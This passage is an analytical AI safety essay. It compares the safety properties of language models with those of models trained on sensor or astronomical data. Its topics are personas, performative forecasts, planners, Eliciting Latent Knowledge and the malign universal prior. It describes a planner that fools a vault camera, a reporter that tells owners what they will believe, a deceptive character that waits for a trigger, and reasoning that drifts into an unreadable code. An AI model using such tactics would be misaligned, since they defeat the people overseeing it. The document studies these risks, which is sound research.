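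Suppose that before post-training, a model gives a 90 per cent probability that the Assistant is a careful programmer, 9 per cent that it is a careless one and 1 per cent that it is a malicious one. The three would put a security flaw into ordinary code in 1, 30 and 90 per cent of cases respectively. After one training example in which the Assistant inserts a flaw, the probabilities become 20, 60 and 20 per cent, which makes the malicious programmer 20 times as likely as before. If the user had asked for the flaw, perhaps for a lesson on security, all three would have been about equally likely to supply it, so the probabilities would barely have changed.

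Experiments show this pattern. Training a language model to write insecure code made it express a wish to harm people or take over the world, but the effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and said there were 38 American states. Researchers also found a direction in the internal values of several assistants that corresponds to the AI assistant persona. It was already present before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful professionals.

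Three claims about safety depend on this picture. One is that the characters are human-like. If an assistant became dangerous, Marks and colleagues would expect familiar causes such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Auditors would know what to look for and could compare the network's activations during a suspicious reply with those during stories about human deceivers.

Another claim is that people can choose the character in plain language, through either a prompt or training documents. After researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", it answered in German when told to be Pangolin, although the training included no examples of German replies. Marks and colleagues therefore suggest adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data. They cite a 2026 experiment in which the assistant behaved better when the data contained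 more descriptions of well-behaved AI, and worse when it contained more descriptions of badly behaved AI.

The remaining claim is that people can read the character's reasoning. Many assistants write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor it. Marks and colleagues don't know whether it will stay readable. The text should continue to resemble human thinking if the model treats it as the Assistant's thoughts, but further training could turn it into a code people can't read if the model treats it as scratch work for finding an answer.

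None of these claims applies to a weather model. Meteorologists can read its forecast maps, but these show only its predictions, and nobody can read the numbers in its intermediate steps as reasoning. Only the more general idea of training as evidence still applies. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of thermometers, and engineers train it further on readings from one town that are too high at night. These readings are evidence that the thermometer is beside a warm wall, and the model might then predict unusually mild nights there all year round. The competing explanations are about walls and instruments, so nobody can correct them by appealing to good character.

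Human authorship doesn't guarantee a good character, either. When researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about concealing a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in stories of AI takeover. A sincere character and a false one can also behave identically at first. As one LessWrong commenter pointed out, a story about a nice character and a story about a treacherous one may contain the same words until page 72.

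*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument but raises a different problem. No training text records how a superintelligent assistant (one far more capable than people) behaves. If reinforcement learning produced such an assistant, the model would have to extrapolate from the characters in its training text, and the result might differ from what people would want on reflection. Weather models similarly have to extrapolate to predict a storm stronger than any on record.

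### A model of alien writing

A thought experiment from a LessWrong discussion helps separate the effects of training on any text from the effects of training on human text. The participants imagined a language model trained on the text of an alien civilisation, such as the Klingons of *Star Trek*. One participant expected it to be much like a model trained on English. Either could write a whole file of computer code without getting tired, and neither would remember its previous sessions. They would also learn the same mathematics and chemistry, since vinegar and baking soda react the same way on every planet.

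Another participant replied that what a network learns depends on its data, and that the Klingon data would lack human beings. A model must learn how people judge moral dilemmas to predict English text well, but not to predict Klingon text. The participant acknowledged that the English model only predicts these judgements, and could equally well predict the choices of fictional aliens. But careful prompting or reinforcement learning can connect the prediction to an action. If the model's answer to a dilemma determines which command a computer executes, human moral judgement has influenced what happens.

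The participant also mentioned Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model provides some of the ratings that people would otherwise give during post-training. This probably wouldn't work if the model's judgements had nothing to do with human ones. Its success is therefore reasonable evidence that models learn something about human preferences from text, though it doesn't show that an assistant will act on those preferences in every situation.

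A third participant thought both views could be right, and they concern different parts of the data. Every large corpus contains information about nature, much of which instruments can supply directly, but information about human values comes only from records in which people appear. The Klingon text has authors, so someone who knew the language could describe a character to the model and read its replies, but the character would be a Klingon. Choosing a character by describing it therefore requires text written by authors, and getting a human-like character requires authors who write about people.

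The human share of the training data can also decline. The commenter who divided the hope into two parts worried about language models learning more and more from other models' text. Small errors in imitation could accumulate over several generations until the characters were no longer reliably human-like, even though every document was still fluent English.

### Whether imitation is itself the danger

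Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, consider imitating people a source of danger. People deceive one another and try to preserve themselves, and a capable system that imitates them may do the same. Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative design, Scientist AI, that would explain observations instead of imitating or pleasing people. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use the theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty when the evidence allowed more than one explanation.

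The difference between imitating and explaining matters even when the system learns from text. Suppose a thousand people write online that herbal tea cured their colds. A model that imitates them will tend to repeat the claim. A system that looks for explanations could treat each post as evidence about both the writer and the world, and conclude that most colds end within a week or two whatever people drink. On this view, a model of starlight has an advantage over a language model because its data contains no deceivers to imitate.

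Byrnes and Bengio seem to draw opposite conclusions about imitation, largely because they expect the system to do different things. Byrnes is concerned with agents, which get their motives either from imitating people or from a reward that someone may have specified badly. Bengio's Scientist AI isn't supposed to act, so it doesn't need kind motives. The disagreement returns if someone attaches Scientist AI to a program that chooses actions, as the engineer did with the model of the heated building.

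One proposed use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail that would estimate whether another AI's planned action is likely to cause harm and block it if the risk is too high. This requires a concept of harm. A model trained only on instrument readings could predict that an action will heat a room to 60 °C, but not that people would object. So even if imitation is dangerous, a guardrail needs some information from people about what matters to them. It may be safer to use their writing as evidence than as behaviour to copy.

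### Whether safety training in words reaches other outputs

Most safety training for assistants uses conversations. In another online exchange, two writers discussed whether such training would also restrain a system that designs proteins. One doubted that methods for stopping a chatbot from offending its users would stop a "biologist-bot" from accidentally killing patients. The other answered that developers could apply the same technique directly to the biological designs if they could build a model of which designs people prefer. The effect of training on language alone would depend on how well the system connected its words to its designs.

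If the connection between a system's plans in language and its protein designs is poor, a harmless plan won't ensure a harmless protein, but the system also can't use its skill at planning in language to design better proteins. If the connection is good, restraints on the plan should extend to the design, because the plan correctly describes what the system is making.

The argument is sensible but leaves a gap between these cases, because a plan can be accurate and still omit the dangerous detail. Suppose a factory system writes "reduce the pressure in tank 4" and then outputs a valve setting of 0.7. The sentence matches the setting and anyone could approve it, but it doesn't mention that the gas will flow into a weaker tank next door. Training that rewards only acceptable sentences does nothing to correct the setting. The people who rate the system's outputs may not recognise that the setting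 is dangerous, whereas most readers of a chatbot's reply can recognise an insult.

The biologist-bot was hypothetical, so the exchange doesn't show how far restraints spread in practice. A model that handles only measurements has no language for the training to work on, so engineers have to limit its outputs directly or restrain whatever program acts on its predictions.

### What reinforcement learning changes

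These claims are about base models, but the assistants of 2026 have also been trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning. One LessWrong commenter recalls telling newcomers to AI safety that a language model would stay close enough to a simulator to be safe after a little further training. The commenter later decided that this was wrong.

Byrnes thought in 2025 that imitation still explained about 99 per cent of what language models could do. He illustrated this with partly invented figures for a difficult mathematical proof. A network with random parameters might write the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Prediction training raises this to 0.1 per cent, reinforcement learning from human or AI ratings to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30 per cent. Getting from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 30 per cent takes about 164 doublings, and prediction training accounts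 for 156 of them, or 95 per cent. But the last eight doublings, though a small share of the total, make a large difference to behaviour, because they turn a system that almost always fails into one that succeeds nearly a third of the time.

Byrnes also explains how reinforcement learning could weaken the benefits of imitation. Suppose that 60 per cent of a base model's behaviour is nice and would stay nice, 5 per cent is nice only until a chance for betrayal appears, and 35 per cent is rude or incoherent. Training on people's ratings removes the last group, but raters can't tell the other two apart, so their shares rise to 92 and 8 per cent and the ratio between them stays at 12 to 1. That ratio came from human writing, in which nice behaviour usually isn't a cover for treachery. Training on checkable problems rewards success by any means, and Byrnes expects it to shift the ratio towards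 treachery. His evidence included heavy users' reports that the newer reasoning models lied and cheated more, which are suggestive but aren't measurements.

Marks and colleagues are less sure that the personas are losing their influence. They didn't find that personas became a worse guide to assistants' behaviour as developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, though this too is an impression. They also report that assistants still behave like base models outside conversations. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the words as part of a computer file and continued the file.

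Another of their experiments shows that post-training can change the simulator as well as the character. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which a user was about to toss a coin, so the model was writing the user's words rather than the Assistant's. Heads would lead to a probability puzzle, which the Assistant likes, and tails to a request for help poisoning a city's water, which it dislikes. The model gave heads a probability of 88 per cent and tails 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave the two sides about equal chances.

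The physics analogy fits the base model here but not the assistant, because the laws of physics don't make coins land the way anyone prefers. Marks and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that the network acquired preferences of its own or that the Assistant's traits spread into everything the model generates. The experiment doesn't show which is right, but it does show that we can't assume a model is still a neutral rule after post-training.

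Marks and colleagues name industrial sensors among the cases where personas might matter less. Developers now train assistants to do things that a helpful person might do, so reusing a human-like character is an easy way for the network to succeed. That would be less true of a system that read industrial sensors or genetic data, or one that directly operated hundreds of factories. AlphaZero's success shows that reinforcement learning can teach a randomly initialized network to play well without human examples. An agent trained that way on sensor data would lack both protections the commenter hoped for, because its training would score consequences and it would have no human-like character.

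The table sorts the claims for models trained only by prediction. Its last three columns show which claims still hold when the training data is text written by aliens, street video without recorded controls, or a record of starlight.

| Claim | What the data must contain | Alien text | Street video | Starlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training gives no direct incentive to seek power | Nothing in particular, as long as the record is fixed in advance | Holds | Holds | Holds |
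| The model is a rule, not an agent | Nothing in particular | Holds as well as for human text | Holds as well as for human text | Holds, but there is little to explain |
| The model can simulate agents with any goals | Evidence of how agents behave | Holds, mainly for aliens | Holds for what the camera can show | Has nothing to apply to |
| Imitation supplies human-like behaviour | Human actions in a form the system can repeat | Fails | Fails | Fails |
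| The characters are human-like | People, in writing or in recordings | Holds only where aliens resemble people | Holds for how people move | Fails |
| Users can choose a character in plain language | Written descriptions of characters | Holds in the aliens' language | Fails | Fails |
| People can read the reasoning | Written reasoning | May hold for readers of the language | Fails | Fails |
| Safety training in words restrains the output | Words connected to the output | May hold in the aliens' language | Fails | Fails |

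## Risks that remain when the data has no author

The safety claims that hold even for a model of starlight apply to a model trained on a record that can no longer be changed. People may later publish the model's forecasts, retrain it on what happened next or connect it to machinery. Each of these steps can create new risks, even when the data has no human author.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

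A bank that expects a customer to default on a loan may charge a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions performative when they influence their own outcomes in this way.

Ordinary training looks for the parameters, θ, that give the lowest average loss on data from a fixed source. If predictions are performative, the source changes with the model, and Perdomo and colleagues write it as D(θ). The average loss of the model in use, which they call its performative risk, is

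PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss on one example Z. The parameters now appear in two places. A model can have a low risk because it predicts the data well, or because its forecasts make the data easy to predict.

Only the first is possible with starlight. Most of the stars Kepler observed are hundreds or thousands of light years away, so the light a telescope records tonight left them long before anyone made a forecast. D(θ) is therefore the same for every θ. Traffic and markets can respond to forecasts because drivers and traders see them and change their plans.

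A prediction can change the outcome it predicts only if something connects the two. A forecast of a room's temperature can change the temperature if a program uses it to set the heating, but a traffic forecast that nobody sees or uses changes nothing. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, states that performative predictions occur whenever a prediction concerns people, which wrongly includes the unused traffic forecast and leaves out the heating forecast. Astronomers who use a model's forecasts to point a telescope don't change the sky, but they do change which observations of it are recorded.

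A model can get a better score by influencing the outcome it predicts. Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's weekly forecast of the chance of a run on a bank. If the forecast is above 50 per cent, so many readers withdraw their money that the chance of a run rises to 99 per cent. Otherwise, it stays at 30 per cent.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
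| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

The forecasts of 0.3 and 0.99 are both self-confirming, meaning that each equals the probability that results from making it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues call such a forecast a fixed point in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). Both forecasts are accurate, but 0.99 has less than a tenth of the expected loss because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. Even a forecast of 0.6, which badly understates the danger it creates, has a lower expected loss than the accurate forecast of 0.3. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, but such a rule guarantees the best expected score for the true probability only when the forecast can't affect that probability.

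In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, readers respond more gradually, and there are three fixed points, at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the fixed point with the best expected score never lies between two others. Under log loss, 10 and 90 per cent would tie for the best expected score, since log loss rewards certainty whether or not the bank survives.

Even when there is only one fixed point, an exaggerated forecast can have a lower expected error than an accurate one. Suppose the chance that a share price falls tomorrow is 64 per cent plus a fifth of the published forecast. The only self-confirming forecast is 80 per cent, and its expected squared error is 0.160. A forecast of 90 per cent raises the true chance to 82 per cent and has an expected squared error of 0.154. The error is lower because the exaggerated forecast makes the fall more certain.

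Oesterheld and colleagues prove that cases like this exist for every strictly proper scoring rule. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, using a rule equivalent to squared error. On average, the best-scoring forecast was a distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it led to. For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. However, these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with one might predict poorly over much of the range. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every case.

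Ordinary training doesn't automatically exploit this weakness. At each step, the training program moves the forecast towards the observed outcome, without calculating how a different forecast would have changed that outcome. If the newspaper's model starts with a forecast of 0.4, runs follow in 30 per cent of weeks and the forecast drifts towards 0.3. If it starts at 0.6, it drifts towards 0.99. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that such training can lead to a fixed point without favouring the more predictable one. Which fixed point the model reaches depends on accidents such as its starting parameters.

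Retraining may also never settle on a stable forecast. Suppose drivers take other roads when the forecast chance of a traffic jam is above 50 per cent, which reduces the actual chance to 10 per cent, while a lower forecast leaves it at 80 per cent. No forecast then matches the chance that results from it, and a model that engineers retrain fully every week will alternate between 10 and 80 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining does converge if the loss has a suitable shape and the data changes little enough in response to small changes in the model.

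Selection between finished models is more dangerous than gradual training. Suppose a developer trains ten bank models from different starting points, publishes each one's forecasts for a year and keeps the model with the lowest loss. If any of them settled at 0.99, the developer will keep a model that causes bank runs. This can happen even if nobody rewards a bank run and no model plans one. Oesterheld and colleagues make a similar point about an automated search that ranks learning methods by their accumulated score.

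Checking the forecasts' accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because runs do follow 99 per cent of them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally how to construct predictors that actively shape the data and whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

Markets are a well-known real example. The Black–Scholes–Merton model is a formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give someone the right to buy or sell later at an agreed price. According to a study by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, which *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites, the formula "made itself true" by shaping what traders did. The model affected prices even though nobody wrote them the way someone writes a novel.

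The simplest remedy is to score a model only on outcomes that its forecasts couldn't have affected. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a post that builds on janus's work, discusses this for text, where it means scoring only on documents people have already written. The post gives two drawbacks. Developers can't train the model on people's ratings of its output, and the model may be poor at predicting a future in which people use it. The second drawback applies to traffic forecasts too, since a model trained only on traffic data from before navigation apps would miss their effect.

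*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes that several predictors compete in a zero-sum game, where one gains only what another loses. If two models both forecast a bank run at 0.99, the run improves both scores equally, so neither gains an advantage. The proposal is mainly for people who compare forecasts for several possible actions before choosing one.

The basic incentive comes from the score and from the forecast's influence on the outcome, so it exists whether or not the training data has an author. Training on authored text can strengthen that influence, because a language model can produce text with reasons for readers to withdraw their money, while a model of bank balances outputs only a number.

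### Searching a model for actions

The newspaper's model influenced events without anyone intending it to. Engineers can also deliberately use a model to choose actions by attaching a planner to it. A planner is a program that tries sequences of actions in the model, scores each predicted result with a reward, and carries out the sequence with the highest score.

Engineers might train a model on years of readings from a hydroelectric dam, including the water level, gate settings and power output. The model learns what happens after each setting, and a planner uses its predictions to choose future settings. If the gates have four settings and the planner chooses one per hour for ten hours, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. Suppose the reward is the amount of electricity generated in those ten hours. The planner will tend to use as much water as the turbines can take, because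 water left in the reservoir adds nothing to the reward. The model may predict all the results perfectly, including flooded fields downstream, but the flooding won't affect the planner's choice because the reward depends only on electricity.

The dam's model is still just a transition rule, and it would give equally good predictions to a planner whose goal was to protect the fields. But the system as a whole pursues a goal, so building a simulator into a larger system can be unsafe even if the simulator itself has no goals.

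Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, is a working example. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a version for robots on less than 62 hours of recordings that included the movements of a robot arm. The model predicts how an internal description of the scene will change, not the pixels, so it doesn't meet janus's strict definition. To have the arm move a cup, a user supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner searches for arm movements whose predicted result is closest to the picture, has the arm make the first one, and searches again.

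The goal here comes entirely from the picture and the measure of closeness. Knocking over a vase makes the result worse if the picture shows the vase upright, but breaking a vase outside the picture doesn't affect the result. The training videos may show many people avoiding breaking vases, but the model uses the videos only to predict what happens, so they don't add that preference to the goal.

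Searching also makes prediction errors more serious. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are all worthless, and the model's estimate of each plan's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will seem to be worth about 3.2, or about 4.9 if the planner compares a million plans. A more thorough search therefore leads the planner to act on a larger error. Models tend to make their largest errors in situations that were rare in training, so the search may lead to the situations in which the model is least reliable. An ordinary rollout is less exposed to this problem because it mostly follows outcomes to which the model assigns high probability.

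*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* uses this difference to argue for using generative models without planners. If someone asks a good model of the world for a future with a lot of paperclips, the most likely answer is that a person buys a lot of paperclips at a store. A planner that maximises paperclips would look for the future with the most paperclips, however unlikely that future would otherwise be.

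The same method can work with measurements. A model of a paperclip factory could learn from 1,000 days of machine readings, and a user could then ask for a day like the 50 most productive ones. The model would probably generate a day with fewer breakdowns or an extra shift. A planner might instead run the machines without the pauses that let them cool, which no operator had tried. Generating a day is safer than using the planner, but it becomes riskier as the request becomes more extreme. If the user asks for twice the highest output on record, no recorded day shows how to reach it, and the model has to extrapolate.

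A good reply in favour of planners is that their reward is written down in one place, where engineers can read and change it, whereas nobody can point to the part of an AI assistant's network that holds its preferences. Engineers can also limit the gate settings, shorten the period that the planner considers or require a person to approve each plan. A few fixed limits may be enough for a dam. They are less convincing for a system that can take thousands of kinds of action, because its engineers would have to think of every way a high reward could come with unacceptable harm.

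Training on text written by people would help with this problem. A base language model asked for a plan starts from the kinds of plans people write, and people usually take for granted that nobody should flood a neighbour's fields. Planning with a sensor model has no such human starting point. Text doesn't remove the risk, because a planner can also search through a language model's predictions, and reinforcement learning can weaken what the model learned by imitation.

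### When the camera shows a safe diamond

The dam's planner can measure electricity with a meter, but many goals are harder to measure. If a planner scores sensor readings, changing the readings may be easier than reaching the goal. The research group ARC described this problem in its December 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In the report, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions may tamper with the cameras so that the pictures look good whatever is happening.

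The report's main example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's locks and machinery, and the owner watches the diamond through a camera. If someone steals the diamond and puts a convincing photograph in front of the lens, the owner sees the same image they would see if the diamond were safe.

Suppose the planner considers two plans. If it locks the doors, a thief might still break in, so there is a 95 per cent chance that the camera will still show a diamond tomorrow. If it fixes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the chance is 99.9 per cent. A planner that scores only the picture will choose the photograph, and it can do so even when both of the prediction model's forecasts are correct.

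ARC proposes getting the missing information from the prediction model. To predict that the picture won't change when a thief takes the diamond, the model may need to represent the photograph on the lens. ARC calls this latent knowledge, meaning information that the model uses but doesn't output. The open problem is how to train the model to output it.

An obvious method is to add a reporter, a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?", and train it on cases where people know the answer. A reporter could do well in training either by translating the prediction model's internal representation of the diamond or by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe. The person's belief is correct in every training case, so both kinds of reporter give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only when the camera image misleads the person,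 which is when the owner most needs a truthful answer.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the same failure in a hypothetical language model that gives whatever answer the questioner is most likely to believe. When asked whether it is now completely honest, the model answers "yes" because it predicts that the questioner will believe it. Training that never distinguishes the truth from the questioner's opinion does not favor true answers over answers that match that opinion.

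The same difficulty arises with the two rules for planetary orbits, which agree on every planet of the Sun. Many more easy questions about diamonds wouldn't show which reporter the owner had. Researchers can stage a theft and ask the reporter about it, but this tests only methods of deception they have already thought of.

More sensors would help. A scale under the diamond would expose a thief who leaves only a photograph, and the thief would have to fool a second camera from another angle. A second telescope helped Mercader-Perez and colleagues tell a galaxy's properties from a telescope's effects, but nothing was working to make the two telescopes' faults match. A planner that scores actions by the readings of every sensor in the vault will search for actions that make all the readings look right, including actions that fool every sensor.

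Recent studies of measurement predictors give mixed evidence about whether there is any latent knowledge to extract. GraphCast's sea-ice features suggest that a model can hold information about something its sensors don't directly show. But MacMillan and Ouellette recognised these features by comparing them with known ice records, and nobody has such a record for thefts that went unnoticed. If a model spread its information about a theft over as many features as GraphCast uses for a storm, a fact like "the diamond is gone" would be hard to extract.

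The Othello networks of Vafa and colleagues tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves. Similarly, a vault model might treat a safe diamond and a stolen one alike if the sensors would show the same readings in both cases. Prediction training rewards the model for distinguishing them only if some later reading is likely to differ, for example because the thief's van sets off a sensor at the gate. If no reading ever differs, a more basic difficulty is that the model may not have the knowledge ARC wants to extract.

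Deception is hardly a concern for a telescope that observes stars. Its camera has faults, but nobody causes them in order to fool astronomers. Deception becomes a concern when a thief, a planner or anyone else can gain by changing what the sensors show.

A model that has learned from authored text already connects words such as "stolen" and "fake" with many examples, so developers wouldn't have to teach the reporter these ideas from labelled sensor readings alone. But text also contains a lot of evidence about what people believe and how they come to be wrong, which would make it easier for a reporter to learn to predict the owner's opinion instead of the diamond's location.

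### Agents inside a hypothesis

In the vault, engineers added the planner. Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, argued in a 2016 blog post that an ideal predictor could also come under the influence of agents that nobody added and that appear nowhere in its data. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops the argument in more detail.

The ideal predictor uses the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior. This prior gives every computer program that outputs a sequence of symbols a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. To predict the next reading from a camera, the predictor discards all programs that don't reproduce the readings so far and adds up the weights of the rest. Suppose only two programs remain, one of 1,000 bits and one of 990. The shorter one has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight, so it almost completely determines the forecast.

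A program's weight depends only on its length, not on how long it takes to run. A short program that simulates an entire universe for billions of years can therefore outweigh a slightly longer program that gives the same answer at once. Xu lists several ways a program could predict what a person will type next. It could simulate the person's surroundings, the whole Earth, or our universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

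Xu uses an imaginary programming language to explain how the last option could be short, even though it sounds too roundabout. Programmers in this language have to repeat every letter of an ordinary instruction ten times, but one command runs normal text as code. For nearly every task, the shortest program starts with that command and does the rest in normal text. Similarly, the shortest description of our world might go through another universe with simpler laws.

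Xu roughly estimates that 16 bytes might be enough to specify the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading off the output. Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. Specifying one important decision in our world, including the fact that someone is making it with this prior, might take a million bytes. The description of a universe with its own inhabitants would then be a small part of any program that predicts well.

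The inhabitants of such a universe could work out that their world is simple enough to have weight in somebody's prior. They could guess which parts of it would serve as output and use those parts to forecast our camera readings accurately. Their program would then keep its weight while less accurate programs lost theirs. When an important decision came to depend on the next forecast, they could change that forecast to suit their own aims. The change would come from the inhabitants' own choice, which needs no extra instruction in the program and so doesn't make it longer.

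They could also concentrate on the cases they care about. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion would use a version of the prior that favours them, and that one decision in a thousand would be important. Ignoring everything else would multiply their weight in the remaining cases by between a billion and a trillion, equivalent to about 30 to 40 bits of program length. Nobody can observe these quantities, so the guesses illustrate the argument but don't establish how strong the effect would be.

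In a later reply to a critic, *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano retold the argument as a story about a long-lived civilisation whose members come to believe that they live in the imagination of someone thinking about the universal prior. He described the story as not particularly realistic.

This risk remains even if the data contains only temperatures, because the agents come from the possible explanations of the data. They would have little to gain from a record of starlight, since few important decisions depend on the brightness of a distant star. They would have more to gain from readings used to control a power grid.

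One objection is that the inhabitants couldn't find or control the part of their universe that counts as output, because nothing in their world shows them which part that is. Xu reports Christiano's reply that every competing program also needs a complicated instruction for picking the right readings out of its simulated world, so the difficulty of locating the output doesn't count especially against programs that contain agents. This reply addresses program length, but it doesn't show that the inhabitants could correctly guess which part is the output.

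In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) raised an objection based on computing limits. No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so beings inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it, though they could influence its predictions. They can simulate people who use a practical approximation, but a practical predictor has to return answers in a reasonable time and would favour fast programs. A program that simulates a whole universe is extremely slow, so the beings inside it couldn't influence that predictor.

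Even a slow predictor would be hard for beings in another universe to influence. Suppose their universe simulates ours, in which people run a predictor that simulates their universe again. Each level spends most of its time simulating galaxies irrelevant to the forecast, so the inner copy of their universe runs far behind the outer one. By the time the inner copy reaches the moment when the predictor reads its output, that moment is long past in the outer universe, and the beings there can no longer choose what to send.

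A commenter replied that influencing a process doesn't require simulating all of it. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts. nostalgebraist answered that some idealisations fail badly even when they are almost accurate. For example, air flowing past a wing forms a thin layer at the surface that behaves differently from the rest. A calculation that ignores this layer describes most of the air correctly but gets the forces on the wing wrong. An approximation to the universal prior might differ from the prior itself in an equally important way.

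One proposed solution is the speed prior, which adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of a program's running time. A program that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps counts as 100 bits longer, a larger penalty than the 30 to 40 bits that agents might gain by concentrating on important cases. Xu accepts that the speed prior could reduce the agents' influence but thinks that a universe's agents might still succeed if they are very fast.

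Opinion remains divided. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) came to give the argument some credence because the ideal predictor doesn't take into account that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, and an attacker might be able to exploit that kind of error. He still had many reservations.

A reviewer of Xu's post thinks the danger extends beyond the Solomonoff prior to any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations of its own observations. In the reviewer's story, wizards summon a being to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid, decides that someone must be simulating it, and begins to serve the simulators instead of the wizards. Another commenter found this unlike human reasoning, because no theory about other universes would persuade them to stab their own family.

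The corresponding risk in trained networks is inner misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its training objective rewarded. A weather network might predict well because its parameters do nothing else, but it could conceivably contain a process that predicts well only as a means to some other goal. If the two kinds of network give the same forecasts on the training record, they have the same loss, and training can't distinguish them. Xu reports that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to neural networks.

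The universal prior includes every program from the start, while training gradually changes the parameters of a single network that can do only a limited amount of calculation for each forecast. GraphCast is far too small to contain a simulated civilisation, so the argument about the universal prior gives no reason to suspect it. But a network's goal would not have to come from another universe. In a much larger network, inner misalignment would require only some kind of goal and the ability to plan for it. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* considers the possibility that a supposed generative model is an optimiser that predicts as a means to an end. The post gives some reasons to think this unlikely but says they aren't strong.

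The argument about the universal prior applies whether or not the data has an author, because the prior includes programs that contain agents before any data arrives. For a trained network, text probably makes inner misalignment easier, because it rewards the network for representing agents and their plans, and some of it describes how developers train and test AI. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* describes a deceptive character that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody had factored the number when the model's training text appeared, so the factors would be a sign that the model was in real use. A record of starlight contains no agents to learn from and no information about who will use the forecasts.
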